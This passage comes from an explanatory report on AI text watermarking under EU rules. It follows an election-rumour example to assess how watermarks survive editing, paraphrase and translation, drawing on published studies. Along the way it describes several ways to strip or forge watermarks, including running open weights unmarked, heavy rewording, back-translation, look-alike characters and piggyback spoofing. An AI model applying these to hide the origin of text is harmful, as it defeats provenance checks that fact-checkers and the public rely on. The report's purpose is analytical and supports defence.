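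Checking for the watermark later would be harder than adding it. When a user forwards Meta AI's answer to a group, WhatsApp's server receives only the encrypted version, so it can't test the text. The test would have to run on a user's phone or use a copy that someone chose to hand over.

The Code encourages companies to offer their detectors inside "distribution and communication platforms", and to make downloadable detectors work on phones where possible. A detector on Dev's phone could check a message without showing it to Meta. But if the detector needed the secret key, WhatsApp would have to put that key on billions of phones, where someone could extract it and use it to remove or forge watermarks. WhatsApp could instead add a button that sends a single message to a detector run by Meta. That would protect the key, but Meta would receive a message it otherwise couldn't read.

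Meta could also use a visible label. The WhatsApp app on Anita's phone can detect when she forwards an answer from her chat with Meta AI, so it could in principle attach an "AI" tag, much as it attaches the "Forwarded" label. She could remove the tag by copying and pasting the text. The Code encourages AI companies to let users add visible labels to their output, but doesn't require it.

WhatsApp has even less responsibility for text from other companies' chatbots. The European Commission says services that only transmit other people's AI content have no duty under the Act to label it, though it strongly encourages them to preserve any marks. If Anita pastes in an answer from ChatGPT, Article 50 doesn't require WhatsApp to identify it as AI-generated.

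### Models that people run themselves

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine its predictions. Anyone with a suitable computer can download the weights and run the model without using the developer's service.

This makes it easy to avoid a watermark. The pattern comes from the software that picks each token, not from the weights. A chatbot company controls that software on its own servers, but Anita controls it when she runs the model on her laptop. She can run the model with ordinary random numbers, which leaves no watermark. If the developer included watermarking code with the download, she could switch it off or delete it.

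EU law leaves a gap for open-weight models, because Article 50 of the AI Act applies to AI systems and not to models on their own. A finished chatbot is a system, so its provider must mark its output, even if the chatbot is free and open-source. A developer who publishes only the weights has no such duty, although the European Commission encourages model developers to help with marking. If another company builds a chatbot from those weights and offers it in the EU, that company must mark the output. Someone who runs the same model on their own laptop can still produce unmarked text.

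People with the strongest reason to hide a message's origin can choose a model that leaves no mark, which limits what any watermarking law can achieve against them. Such a law can still help trace text from the many people who use a popular chatbot and give no thought to tracing.

### Who can use the detectors

Under the Code, anyone who might come across a company's AI-generated content should generally be able to check it for free. But companies may limit checks of text watermarks to approved experts until better methods become standard, because the results can be misleading. These experts include fact-checkers, journalists, independent researchers, regulators, police and civil society organisations, and companies must let them run as many checks as they need for free.

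A public detector could mislead people if few of the messages they submit are watermarked. If 10 of every 1,000 messages carried ChatGPT's watermark, then at the rates OpenAI reports for 200-token psychology passages, the detector would flag 8 of those 10 and about 10 of the other 990, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. An expert can treat a match as one clue among several, but people in a family group chat might take it as proof.

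Anthropic's detector is in private preview, and organisations apply for access through a form. OpenAI takes applications from researchers and expert organisations and decides case by case. Its tool reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark, and doesn't reveal the user, the prompt or the conversation.

It is less clear whether either company would accept a tipline outside the EU. A tipline is an account to which people send suspicious messages for fact-checking, and many of the relevant messages circulate in countries such as India and Brazil. The Code covers detectors that companies make available in the EU, so it doesn't clearly give an Indian tipline a right to use them. Anthropic lists fact-checkers and media among the eligible groups without saying where they must be based, but it specifies "EU civil society groups", so an Indian newsroom's tipline might qualify while an Indian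 charity's might not. OpenAI decides case by case.

An Indian tipline would get more use from Anthropic's detector than from OpenAI's if it had access to both, because Claude's text carries a watermark in India and ChatGPT's normally doesn't.

When an organisation with access submits a text, the Code requires the company to delete it as soon as it has tested it. The company may not use the text for other purposes, with narrow exceptions such as preventing abuse. A fact-checker can therefore submit a message from a private group without adding it to a permanent archive. But this also means that a detector check doesn't start a search of the company's chat logs, so anyone who wants to know which account generated the notice has to ask separately.

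The fact-checker can also download a signed result that includes the time, the detector's name or address, and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the submitted text. If someone disputes the result, anyone with the same text can recalculate the hash and confirm that this was the version tested.

### Connecting the detectors

A fact-checker who doesn't know which chatbot to suspect might have to apply to six companies for access and run six tests on one message. Each extra test raises the risk of a false alarm.

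The Code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Bontcheva and colleagues offer several ways to do this. Companies can adopt a standard method of access, so that one tool can send a message to the right detectors and read the replies. They can build a shared detector that covers every participating company. They can also put a publicly readable "signpost" in the text that shows which company's detector to use. Any other solution is acceptable if it works about as well.

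A standard method of access or a shared detector would save the fact-checker time, but wouldn't reduce false alarms if the tool still tested for every watermark. A signpost could do both, because the fact-checker would need only one test. But a signpost is hard to place in a pasted message. Hidden characters are fragile, and a second pattern in the wording would have to share the watermark's limited set of word choices. The Code partly addresses this problem by requiring that the solution not weaken a text's other watermarks.

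## Does a watermark survive editing and paraphrase?

A text watermark survives exact copying, and it usually survives trimming if enough text is left. Rewording does much more damage because each token's seed comes from the tokens before it, so changing one word also spoils the evidence from the words that follow. In some tests, a single paraphrase removed nearly all of the signal.

Forwarding a message doesn't weaken its watermark because the words stay the same. Anita's 260-token notice would score 7.4 after one forward or fifty. Whether the watermark survives depends on how people edit the text along the way.

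### Trimming and mixing

Bilal cut the notice from 260 tokens to 120. If he only deleted whole sentences, about 45% of the remaining tokens are still green, and z falls from 7.4 to 5.1 because there are fewer tokens to count.

Bilal's cuts also weaken the watermark slightly at each join, because the first token after a deleted sentence now follows a different word and the tester recreates the wrong green list for it. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, point out that an edit affects as many of the following tokens as the seed uses preceding ones. If the seed uses only the preceding token, five joins spoil five tokens and z is 4.8. If it uses the last four tokens, as SynthID-Text does, the joins spoil 20 tokens and z is 4.2. Bilal's version passes narrowly either way. If stock phrases had kept Anita's notice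 to 35% green, the trimmed version would score at most 2.5.

Mixing in unmarked text makes a watermark harder to detect, even though all the marked words are still there. Suppose Bilal puts his 120 tokens in the middle of 480 he typed himself. The marked passage still contributes 24 more green tokens than expected by chance, but the usual random variation in the count rises from 4.7 tokens to about 10.6, so z drops from 5.1 to 2.3. Making a text five times as long with unmarked words divides z by the square root of five.

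A tester can respond by scanning the message for its highest-scoring stretch, a method called WinMax. Each extra stretch gives unwatermarked text another chance to score high by coincidence, so the tester needs a higher threshold.

### Replacing words

If an editor replaces half the words in a marked text, the remaining half is still 45% green, and the new half is 25% green, like any unmarked text. The overall rate falls to 35%, which gives a z-score of 3.3 at 200 tokens and 1.5 at 40. Both are below the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use.

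The real loss is larger, because this calculation assumes that every surviving word keeps its seed. With a one-token seed, a word counts only if the word before it also survived. If the editor's replacements fall at random, a quarter of the text still counts. With a four-token seed, five tokens in a row have to survive, so only about 1 in 32 tokens counts.

| What the editor did | Green rate | z at 40 tokens | z at 200 tokens | Tokens needed for a z of 4 |
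|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 2.9 | 6.5 | 75 |
| Replaced half the words, all seeds intact | 35% | 1.5 | 3.3 | 300 |
| Replaced half at random, one-token seed | 30% | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1,200 |
| Replaced half at random, four-token seed | 25.6% | 0.1 | 0.2 | About 77,000 |

The last row is close to a worst case. People tend to rewrite one phrase and leave the next alone, which leaves runs of the original words intact. If Bilal rewrote the first half of a text and left the second unchanged, the result would be close to the 35% row.

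Light corrections have little effect on detection in a long message. A 200-token text with 90 green tokens needs only 75 to pass the test, and each spoiled token lowers the green count by 0.2 on average, so the text still passes with about 75 spoiled tokens. That allows 37 scattered replacements with a one-token seed, or 15 with a four-token seed. Fixing the spelling or changing the name of a city would leave the watermark detectable. A 40-token message fails the test even before anyone edits it.

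Some edits change the tokens but not what a reader sees. Feng and colleagues replaced some letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, and a test on the raw characters then detected only 33.6% of marked texts. When the software converted the text to a standard form before calculating the seeds, during both writing and testing, it detected all of them.

### The early evidence on human paraphrase

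"On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models," a follow-up study by the green list's inventors presented in 2024, tests the watermark on text that people reworded, text that a language model without a watermark paraphrased, and text mixed into longer human-written documents.

The watermark remained detectable after both kinds of paraphrase, given enough text. People who reword a passage tend to keep fragments of the original, and the evidence from those fragments accumulates as the text gets longer. After strong human paraphrase, the test needed an average of 800 tokens (about 600 English words, or three times the length of Anita's notice) at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

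The result fits the arithmetic above. An 800-token text has to be about 31.5% green to reach that false positive rate. If the text started at 45% green, the paraphrase removed about two-thirds of the signal, which puts the loss between the 35% and 30% rows, closer to the 30% row.

### SynthID-Text under each kind of change

Han and colleagues tested SynthID-Text against a similar range of changes in 2025. They used 200 watermarked and 200 unwatermarked texts from a small model, each 200 tokens long.

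| Change | Marked texts caught | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Synonyms for up to 30% of words | 98% | 0.5% |
| Synonyms for up to 50% of words | 91% | 3.5% |
| Synonyms for up to 70% of words | 82% | 3.5% |
| Pasted with 5 times as much other text | 98.5% | 27% |
| Pasted with 10 times as much other text | 99.5% | 53% |
| Mild paraphrase | 92% | 12.5% |
| Mild paraphrase with some reordering | 89.5% | 23% |
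| Back-translation through Japanese | 71.5% | 3% |
| Back-translation through Italian | 76% | 11% |
| Back-translation through French | 67.5% | 15.5% |
| Back-translation through Chinese | 67.5% | 22.5% |

The second column is misleading without the third because the researchers chose a new threshold for each row, picking the one that best balanced misses against false alarms. In the pasting rows, that threshold produced many false alarms. With ten times as much surrounding text, it caught almost every marked text but also flagged more than half of the unmarked ones. A second run of the same experiment flagged 43.5% of unmarked texts, which is also too many for the test to be usable.

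The synonym results look surprisingly good, since random changes to 70% of the words should have left almost no intact seeds. One likely explanation is that the percentages are upper limits and fewer words were changed. The software stopped early if it ran out of words with synonyms, and the language model that chose each replacement may sometimes have put the original word back.

Translating a text into another language and back (back-translation) did the most damage overall. For Chinese, the test still flagged three times as large a share of marked texts as unmarked ones, whereas random guessing would flag equal shares, so Han and colleagues are a bit harsh in calling the result only slightly better than random guessing. But the test would be of little help to a tipline. If 10 of every 1,000 messages carried the watermark, it would find about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 223 others.

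Translation quality also matters. Han and colleagues designed a watermark, SynGuard, and translated texts carrying it into Chinese and back with two translators. The test caught 68% of the texts after a small open model translated them and 92% after Google Translate did, with similar false positive rates. A better translation seems to restore more of the original wording, so a good translation app may damage the watermark less than the table suggests.

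### Why tests of paraphrase disagree

*AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports far lower detection rates than Feng and colleagues found for the same kinds of watermark. Both studies paraphrased web text with DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing, and allowed a 1% false positive rate. In *AliMark*, which used 12-sentence passages, the test caught 5.8% of texts marked with SynthID-Text and 0.6% of those marked with green lists. Feng and colleagues caught about 91% and 86%, respectively.

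Both sets of results can be right, because the settings differed:

- **Seed.** Feng and colleagues gave SynthID-Text a seed based on one preceding token, which is sturdier than the four-token seed in Google's design. Li and colleagues used the default settings of a research toolkit.
- **Freedom of wording.** Li and colleagues generated text at a lower temperature, which weakens the watermark.
- **Strength of the paraphrase.** Li and colleagues set DIPPER to change a lot of the vocabulary in every text. Feng and colleagues included gentler settings, some of which only reordered the text.

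A company could therefore correctly report that its watermark survives paraphrase, and a critic could correctly report that it doesn't. A detection rate is only useful together with the seed length, the temperature and the amount of rewording. Asking a chatbot for a thorough rewrite is closer to the harsher test. When Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword the passages, the detection rate for SynthID-Text was 3.4%, and today's chatbots write much better than GPT-3.5 did.

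### Marking the meaning instead of the words

If rewording changes the words but keeps the meaning, a watermark in the meaning should last longer. SemStamp, a method from 2024, applies the green-list idea to whole sentences:

1. When the chatbot finishes a sentence, a second model converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers.
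2. The software divides the space of possible embeddings into regions. The secret key and the region of the last sentence determine which regions are green for the next one.
3. The chatbot drafts next sentences until one falls in a green region.
4. To test a text, the software counts the sentences in green regions and compares the count with chance.

"Polling stations will close at 4 pm" and "Voting ends at four" share almost no words, but they should usually fall in the same region.

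In SemStamp, each sentence still depends on the one before. If a paraphraser splits a sentence in two, the halves have different embeddings, and the sentence after them loses its seed. Li and colleagues found that most of GPT-3.5's paraphrases changed the number of sentences. At a 5% false positive rate, SemStamp's detection rate on texts based on BookSum, a dataset of book passages and summaries, fell from 91% to 22% after GPT-3.5 reworded them. Deleting a random fifth of the sentences also lowered the rate, to around 50%, and Bilal deleted more than half of Anita's notice.

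#### How AliMark deals with lost sentences

AliMark watermarks each sentence without relying on the neighbouring sentences. The company keeps a long secret string of bits (zeros and ones), split into blocks of eight, and each sentence has to match the block at its own position.

The chatbot drafts 64 candidates for every new sentence. The software converts each candidate to an embedding and compares it with eight secret directions. For each direction, the candidate gets a 1 if its embedding points towards it and a 0 if it points away. The chatbot then uses the candidate whose eight bits best match the block. If the bits behave like coin flips, each candidate has a 1 in 256 chance of matching perfectly, so 64 candidates give a 22% chance of at least one perfect match. The chance that the best candidate has at least seven correct bits is about 90%.

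The tester extracts eight bits from each sentence of a message and lines them up with the secret string, leaving gaps where necessary. A gap adds eight points to the score and a wrong bit adds one. An unrelated sentence has about four wrong bits and a marked one has few, so a marked text scores lower than chance predicts. If Bilal deletes the third sentence, the gap adds eight points, but every later sentence still lines up with its own block of the string. The tester also tries merging each pair of neighbouring sentences and splitting each sentence in half, then keeps the lowest score. For 12 sentences, that makes 24 versions of the text, including the original.

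The next table shows how much this helps on the BookSum texts and how much the results depend on length. All figures are detection rates at a 5% false positive rate.

| Length | SemStamp, unedited | SemStamp, reworded by GPT-3.5 | AliMark, unedited | AliMark, reworded by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sentences | 36.8% | 5.7% | 96.8% | 29.2% |
| 8 sentences | 90.3% | 17.6% | 100% | 39.6% |
| 12 sentences | 91.4% | 22.0% | 100% | 66.6% |

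AliMark finds three times as many reworded long passages as SemStamp does. But it still misses about seven in ten reworded four-sentence messages, and more than eight in ten on web text. Short texts are a problem for any method of this kind, because four sentences provide only four pieces of evidence.

The main drawback is the computing power needed to write many drafts of each sentence. When Li and colleagues allowed 8 drafts per sentence instead of 64, the detection rate for reworded 12-sentence texts fell from 66.6% to 29.6%. Servers use less computing power when they write drafts together rather than one by one, but the extra load would still be noticeable for a chatbot with a billion users. The quality of the writing hardly changed, at least as measured by perplexity, which is based on how well another model can predict the text.

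SynGuard, a compromise between the two approaches, still marks individual tokens but uses the meaning of the preceding text to help decide which ones to favour. After a mild paraphrase with reordering, it detected 90% of marked texts, about the same as SynthID-Text, with a false positive rate of 5% instead of 23%. It took roughly twice as long to run. The watermarks that Anthropic and OpenAI have described both work through word choice, so the gains from sentence-level marking don't apply to Anita's notice if she used Claude or ChatGPT.

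### Several rounds of paraphrase

A chain message may be reworded more than once. Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026), in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, had language models paraphrase green-list texts up to eight times in a row. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

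For 1,500-token passages from books, the standard z-score had an AUC of 74.2% after one paraphrase and 66.8% after eight. The first paraphrase caused most of the drop. The choice of paraphraser mattered more than the number of rounds, since a single pass by another model, Gemma-7B, lowered the AUC to 56.5%.

Mansouri and colleagues then improved the detector without changing the watermark. Their method calculates a z-score for each 50-token window, moving forward ten tokens at a time. It also paraphrases the suspect text several more times and measures how much these scores change, because the scores of watermarked text tend to change less. A trained classifier combines both measurements. Its AUC was 96.1% after one paraphrase and 91.2% after eight. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 84% of watermarked texts after one paraphrase, twice as many as the standard test, and 64% after eight.

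This approach works on text already in circulation, as long as the tester has the key. But it needs many windows to compare. A 1,500-token text has 146 and a 300-token text has 26, while a 40-token message is too short to fill one. Every detector in the study did worse on 300-token texts, the shortest tested, than on longer ones.

None of these studies measured how long forwarded messages usually are. A two-sentence rumour of 30 words has about 40 tokens. Han and colleagues used texts of about 200 tokens, and Feng and colleagues scored the first 300 tokens. The four-sentence texts in the AliMark experiments, at perhaps 80 to 100 tokens, come closest to an ordinary chat message. The published results are a fair guide for long chain letters but too optimistic for a short forward that someone has reworded.

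### When the watermark survives but the facts change

A watermark that tolerates edits can make a chatbot look responsible for changes somebody else made. Suppose an election office uses a chatbot to write a correct notice, and somebody changes the closing time from 6 pm to 4 pm. Nearly every token is unchanged, so a test still finds the watermark, and a reader could conclude that the chatbot produced the false time. Researchers call this piggyback spoofing.

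Feng and colleagues propose putting two signals into the same words. The seed for the first uses only the preceding token, so the signal survives most edits. The seed for the second uses all the preceding text, so changing a single word destroys the signal from that point on. If both signals are present, the text is intact, and if only the first is present, someone has altered it. With a 1% false alarm rate, this method recognised between 89.5% and 100% of altered texts, while none of the single watermarks they compared it with recognised more than 23.1%.

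For chat messages, the distinction would often be too strict. If Bilal cut the first sentence of the notice, the fragile signal would disappear from all the others, and his harmless cut would look the same as a changed closing time. But an edit near the end might go unnoticed, because it leaves most of the fragile signal untouched.

### Careless forwarding and deliberate rewriting

A watermark will eventually fail against someone determined to remove it. Feng and colleagues cite a proof that no strong watermark can withstand unlimited rewriting. The intuition is that a watermark can cover only a small share of the good ways to say something, or it would flag human writing too. A person who keeps rewriting will sooner or later reach an unmarked version. Mansouri and colleagues cite a practical attack that evaded the watermarks it targeted more than 96% of the time, although their own detector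 kept an AUC above 80% against it.

Most people who forward a message aren't trying to hide anything. They tap the forward button, or copy the text and add a line of their own, and a long message keeps its watermark either way. This is a good reason to watermark the output of popular chatbots. It also means that laboratory results for heavy paraphrase don't describe what usually happens to a forwarded message.

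The argument is weaker for the messages investigators most want to trace. A person who invents a false notice can reword it before posting, and every later copy then lacks the watermark, even if everyone else forwards it unchanged.

Innocent edits can do the same damage. If Bilal asks another chatbot to shorten the notice, it may reword nearly all of it, and the original watermark is then unlikely to survive. If the second chatbot adds its own watermark, a test may identify Bilal's chatbot but not Anita's.

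## Does a watermark survive translation?

In most tests, translating a text removes nearly all of its watermark. Bilal's shortened notice still contained runs of the chatbot's English that a detector could count, but Chitra's Hindi version contained almost none. Translation can also add a watermark, because a chatbot that watermarks its output also watermarks the translations it writes, even when a person wrote the original.

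### Why translation does more damage than rewording

Translation replaces nearly every token, whereas someone who rewords a paragraph in English usually leaves some phrases alone. The "4" in "4 pm" may remain a digit, but its seed changes because the tokens before it are new. Hindi also puts the verb at the end of the sentence, which changes the word order that the seeds depend on.

A tester can still run the test on Hindi text, because a multilingual model's vocabulary includes Hindi tokens. But the key sorts tokens into green and red without regard to meaning. If "close" was green in Anita's notice, its Hindi equivalent has only the usual 25% chance of being green, so the translation's z would be near zero.

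Google DeepMind (2024) acknowledges that translation can greatly reduce SynthID-Text's confidence scores. The back-translation results in the previous section come from a less severe test than Dev's case, because the second translation restores some of the original wording, and Dev has only the Hindi text.

### Cross-lingual consistency

*Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term cross-lingual consistency for a watermark's ability to keep its strength after translation. In the experiment, the models Baichuan-7B and Llama-2-7B wrote 200-token answers to 500 English prompts, and GPT-3.5 translated the answers into Chinese, Japanese, French and German.

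The group compared three watermarks: the green list, the "unbiased watermark" and SIR. The unbiased watermark leaves the model's odds unchanged on average, as Aaronson's scheme does. SIR bases its bonuses on the meaning of the preceding text instead of the exact tokens.

The researchers measured how much each text's score changed after translation, as a share of the original score. On the two models, the average change was 93% and 90% for green lists, 98% and 97% for the unbiased watermark, and 90% and 84% for SIR. If Anita's notice lost 90% of its score of 7.4, it would score 0.7. About a quarter of unmarked texts score at least that high by chance.

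Green lists lost slightly more of their strength in translation to French and German than to Chinese and Japanese, even though French and German are much closer to English. The scores before and after translation were only weakly correlated, so the most strongly watermarked English texts didn't reliably become the most strongly watermarked translations.

Detection was also poor when Baichuan-7B answered in Chinese and GPT-3.5 translated the answers into English. The AUC was 61% for green lists, 54% for the unbiased watermark and 67% for SIR, compared with 50% for guessing. People can use translation to remove a watermark on purpose.

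#### Giving translated words the same colour

He and colleagues worked out what a green-list watermark would need to survive translation:

1. Words with the same meaning must be on the same list. If "voting" is green, its Hindi equivalent, "matdan", must be green too.
2. The vocabulary must split the same way after passages with the same meaning, whatever their language.

SIR comes close to meeting the second condition if it uses an embedding model that covers several languages. The group's proposed defence, X-SIR, adds the first. It uses bilingual dictionaries to link tokens that are translations of each other, groups them into clusters, and gives every token in a cluster the same bonus.

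In tests with Chinese and Japanese, X-SIR raised the AUC by an average of 22 percentage points over SIR. In French and German, it didn't reduce the loss of watermark strength. He and colleagues attribute this to the model's vocabulary, which covers those languages less well. The dictionaries list whole words, so any word that the tokeniser splits is left out of the clusters.

### Tests in Arabic, Indonesian and Hindi

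Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness and Accuracy of Text Watermarking Under Real-World Cross-Lingual Manipulations*, tested four watermarks in English, Arabic, Chinese and Indonesian: green lists, Aaronson's scheme, X-SIR and Unigram, a green-list variant that keeps the same list for the whole text.

All four watermarks were easy to detect before translation. Afterwards, the AUC for green lists fell as low as 55%, for text translated from Arabic into English. Unigram's lowest AUC was 57%, for translation between English and Arabic in both directions. Unigram has no seed for translation to disturb, so the change of vocabulary must be enough to cause most of the drop. Aaronson's scheme did badly in every language pair. Al Ghanim and colleagues think this is probably due to its longer seed.

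X-SIR held up better, but it was weaker for translations out of English than into it, because its clusters contain more English words. Anita's notice was translated out of English. Al Ghanim and colleagues point out that ordinary users can remove a watermark by accident when they get an answer in one language and then translate and edit it, as Chitra did with Bilal's text.

The closest experiment to Chitra's translation is in *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?* (Mohamed and Gubri, 2025). The model Aya-23 8B wrote 500 texts in English, and Google Translate translated them into 17 languages, including Hindi. The table shows the share of watermarked texts that the tests detected at a 1% false positive rate. For the last column, the software translated each text again before testing it.

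| Translated into | Green lists | X-SIR | Green lists, translated again before testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 23.2% | 15.0% | 58.0% |
| Portuguese | 24.6% | 17.6% | 53.8% |
| Russian | 15.8% | 12.2% | 57.6% |
| Hindi | 12.0% | 5.6% | 64.4% |
| Bengali | 6.8% | 5.5% | 60.4% |
| Tamil | 8.2% | 4.9% | 50.4% |

X-SIR did worse than ordinary green lists in all six languages, even though it was designed to survive translation. The comparison is a little unfair, because X-SIR used a bonus of 1 and the green lists used 2. Clusters can help when the bonus is the same. When Mohamed and Gubri added them to green lists and kept the bonus at 2, the detection rate for Hindi rose from 12% to 19%, though the test still missed about four in five marked texts.

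The researchers trace the problem to words that tokenisers split into pieces. Hebrew was the worst case, with only 0.13% of the dictionary words being single tokens.

Tokenisers can also cause false alarms. In Mohamed and Gubri's Tamil texts, a single token made up 21.5% of all tokens under the Llama 3 tokeniser. Suppose a watermark uses one fixed green list containing a quarter of the vocabulary, and this token is on it. About 41% of the tokens in an unmarked Tamil text would then be green, and a 200-token text would score 5.3, above the usual threshold of 4. A tester therefore needs to know what ordinary human writing scores in each language.

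### Translating the message back

Al Ghanim and colleagues suggested translating non-English text into English before testing it. Mohamed and Gubri built a fuller version of this idea, called STEAM, which produced the last column of the table. It works without any change to the watermark:

1. The software translates the suspect message into several languages, up to 20 from a list of 133. It tries a few at random, then uses the scores and the similarities between languages to choose the rest.
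2. It runs the watermark test on each translation. Instead of assuming that a fixed share of tokens is green by chance, it uses the share it measured in 500 human-written texts in that language.
3. It keeps the highest score.

If the original was in English, translating the Hindi version back into English recovers many of the original words, often in the same order. This raised the detection rate for Hindi from 12% to 64%. The tester doesn't need to know which translation app the sender used. In tests with three translation services, the average AUC across German, Hindi and Hebrew was above 94% for every pairing of the sender's and tester's translators.

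A second translation makes the watermark harder to recover. When the texts passed through German, Korean or Bengali after the first translation, the average AUC fell to 88%. Mohamed and Gubri didn't design STEAM to handle paraphrase, which is common in chain messages.

Short messages remain a problem. Bilal's 120-token version scored at most 5.1 before Chitra translated it. If translating it back restored half of that signal, the score would be at most about 2.5, which is too low to flag.

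### A watermark based on the meaning of each word

*Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) describes dual-embedding watermarking (DEW), which uses one embedding for the preceding text and another for each possible next token, instead of dictionaries or fixed clusters. Tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so they get similar bonuses.

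For each new token, the software takes four steps:

1. It converts the last three tokens into an embedding.
2. It looks up an embedding for each of the 32 most likely next tokens.
3. It uses the secret key to scramble both kinds of embedding, so that an outsider can't predict the bonuses.
4. It measures how closely each candidate's scrambled embedding points in the same direction as the scrambled embedding of the preceding text. Candidates that point the same way get a bonus, and those that point the opposite way get a penalty.

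In the main experiments, the bonus was roughly

b = λ · tanh(a/2)

Here a is the alignment, measured in standard deviations from the value expected by chance, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the watermark. The tanh function keeps the bonus between −λ and λ. With λ at 2.5, a token one standard deviation above chance gets a bonus of about 1.2, which roughly triples its odds. A translated word with a slightly different embedding gets a slightly different bonus, whereas under a green-list watermark it could switch from green to red.

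To test a text, the software recalculates each token's value and adds up the values. Schäfer and colleagues generated 200-token English texts with Llama-3.2-3B and had GPT-4o-mini translate them into German and French. The percentages in the column headings are the target false positive rates.

| Watermark | English, unedited (1%) | German (1%) | German (5%) | French (1%) | French (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
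| Green lists | 99.9% | 2.7% | 8.0% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.9% | 2.3% | 6.1% | 2.5% | 6.9% |
| X-SIR | 91.9% | 29.3% | 56.8% | 21.3% | 48.4% |
| DEW, λ = 2.5 | 99.9% | 52.1% | 90.4% | 29.9% | 75.4% |

DEW did best of the 11 methods compared. SynthID-Text, which Anthropic has adapted for Claude, was barely better than chance after translation. Mohamed and Gubri reported much higher green-list rates, 22% for both German and French, but they used a different model and translator.

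DEW's 90% for German may be overstated. Schäfer and colleagues set their thresholds on unmarked English texts and didn't measure how often the tests flagged unmarked German or French, so the false positive rate in those languages could be higher or lower than 5%. A later version of SemStamp, the sentence-level watermark, caught only 1.9% of the German translations at the 5% setting. The test should flag about 5% of texts even when no watermark is left, so translation itself probably shifted the scores.

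The watermark adds about a quarter to the time needed to write a text and slightly lowers its quality. When GPT-4o-mini compared marked and unmarked texts, the unmarked ones won more often, by 11 percentage points at this strength and 5 at a weaker setting. The watermark may also work less well in Hindi than in German, because it takes word meanings from single tokens and tokenisers split many Hindi words into pieces.

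### Which election languages have researchers tested?

Researchers have tested whether watermarks survive translation from English into several of the main languages of large democracies, including Hindi, Bengali and Tamil in India, Portuguese in Brazil, Spanish in Latin America, and Indonesian. They have also tested Arabic, French and Russian. *Cross-Lingual Summarization as a Black-Box Watermark Removal Attack* (2025) adds Swahili and Amharic, though it combines translation with summarising.

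None of these studies gives detection rates for texts translated into Telugu, Marathi, Urdu, Gujarati, Hausa, Yoruba or Filipino. STEAM's list of 133 languages includes all seven, but only as languages the software can translate a message into. The studies also don't test Hindi typed in Latin letters, which is common in Indian chats, or translate watermarked text from one Indian language into another.

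A chatbot can also write in Hindi from the start, which avoids translation. *TextSeal* (2026) tests a watermark on answers in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. Detection was strongest in Arabic and Chinese and weakest in Japanese, at 51%. But the experiment applied the watermark to the model's reasoning, which users don't normally paste into a chat, so the results are a poor guide to forwarded messages.

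### When translation adds a watermark

A chatbot chooses the words when it translates, so a Hindi translation can carry a strong watermark even if a person wrote all of the English original.

Anthropic warns in its guidance on Claude's marks that text Claude wrote may have no detectable mark after translation. It also warns that a detected mark means Claude may have "generated or processed" the text, so Claude may have only proofread, translated or summarised somebody else's work.

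A model that rewords human writing can also add a watermark to it. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* tested this by having a model reword Wikipedia paragraphs in English, Spanish, French and Russian and add a watermark as it wrote. The watermark worked in all four languages, though a strong one changed the meaning more in the other three than in English. Someone with the key could detect the model's involvement, but the facts and arguments still came from Wikipedia's editors.

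What a test finds in Chitra's Hindi version therefore depends on her translator. The table assumes that the message is long enough to test.

| Who composed the English | Who translated it | Mark in the Hindi | Mistake a reader might make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anita | Claude | Claude's | Thinking that Claude made up the notice |
| Claude | Chitra, by hand | Probably none | Thinking that no AI was involved |
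| Claude | A tool that adds no watermark | Probably none | Thinking that no AI was involved |
| ChatGPT | Claude | Claude's | Thinking that Claude made up the notice |
| Claude | Claude | Claude's | Treating the mark as proof of who wrote the English |

The case in the first row could cause harm. Suppose Anita invents the early closing time and writes the notice herself. Chitra believes it and asks Claude to translate it for her Hindi-speaking neighbours. A fact-checker finds Claude's mark and reports that AI generated the rumour. The detector worked correctly, but the report blames Claude for Anita's lie when Claude only translated it. A more accurate report would say that Claude probably wrote the Hindi wording and that the source of the claim is unknown.

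Fact-checkers often won't know whether a translator adds a watermark. Claude's supported models do, but EU rules exempt translations, so other companies can leave them unmarked. Knowing which model a tool uses may not be enough to tell. Google Translate began using Gemini for text in December 2025, according to *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* (Yao, 2025), but that doesn't show that its translations carry Gemini's watermark.

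A fact-checker with access to Anthropic's detector could test the Hindi text of Dev's message for a watermark from the translator, then translate it into English and test that version for any remaining trace of a watermark from the original author. If Claude did this translation, it would add its own watermark, and the second test could come back positive whoever wrote the notice. A translator that runs on another company's model would avoid this, since each company's key detects only that company's watermark.

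Bilal's message is 120 tokens long, so the second test would probably find nothing even if Claude had written the original. If a tipline has already matched the Hindi message to an English copy, the fact-checker should test that copy instead, because it may still contain the chatbot's exact words.

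## Can AI-written messages be recognised without a watermark?

AI-written messages can sometimes be recognised without a watermark, but not reliably from a single short one. If Anita's chatbot added no watermark, or if Chitra's translation removed it, a fact-checker can try two other methods. A post-hoc detector uses style or statistics to estimate whether a text is AI-written, and needs only the text. Retrieval means searching an AI company's stored answers for a match. It needs the company's help, but it can lead to the conversation that produced the message.

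### How post-hoc detectors work

Some detectors are trained classifiers. Developers collect texts by people and by chatbots, label them, and train a small language model to tell them apart. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers have to retrain a classifier on text from each new chatbot to keep it reliable.

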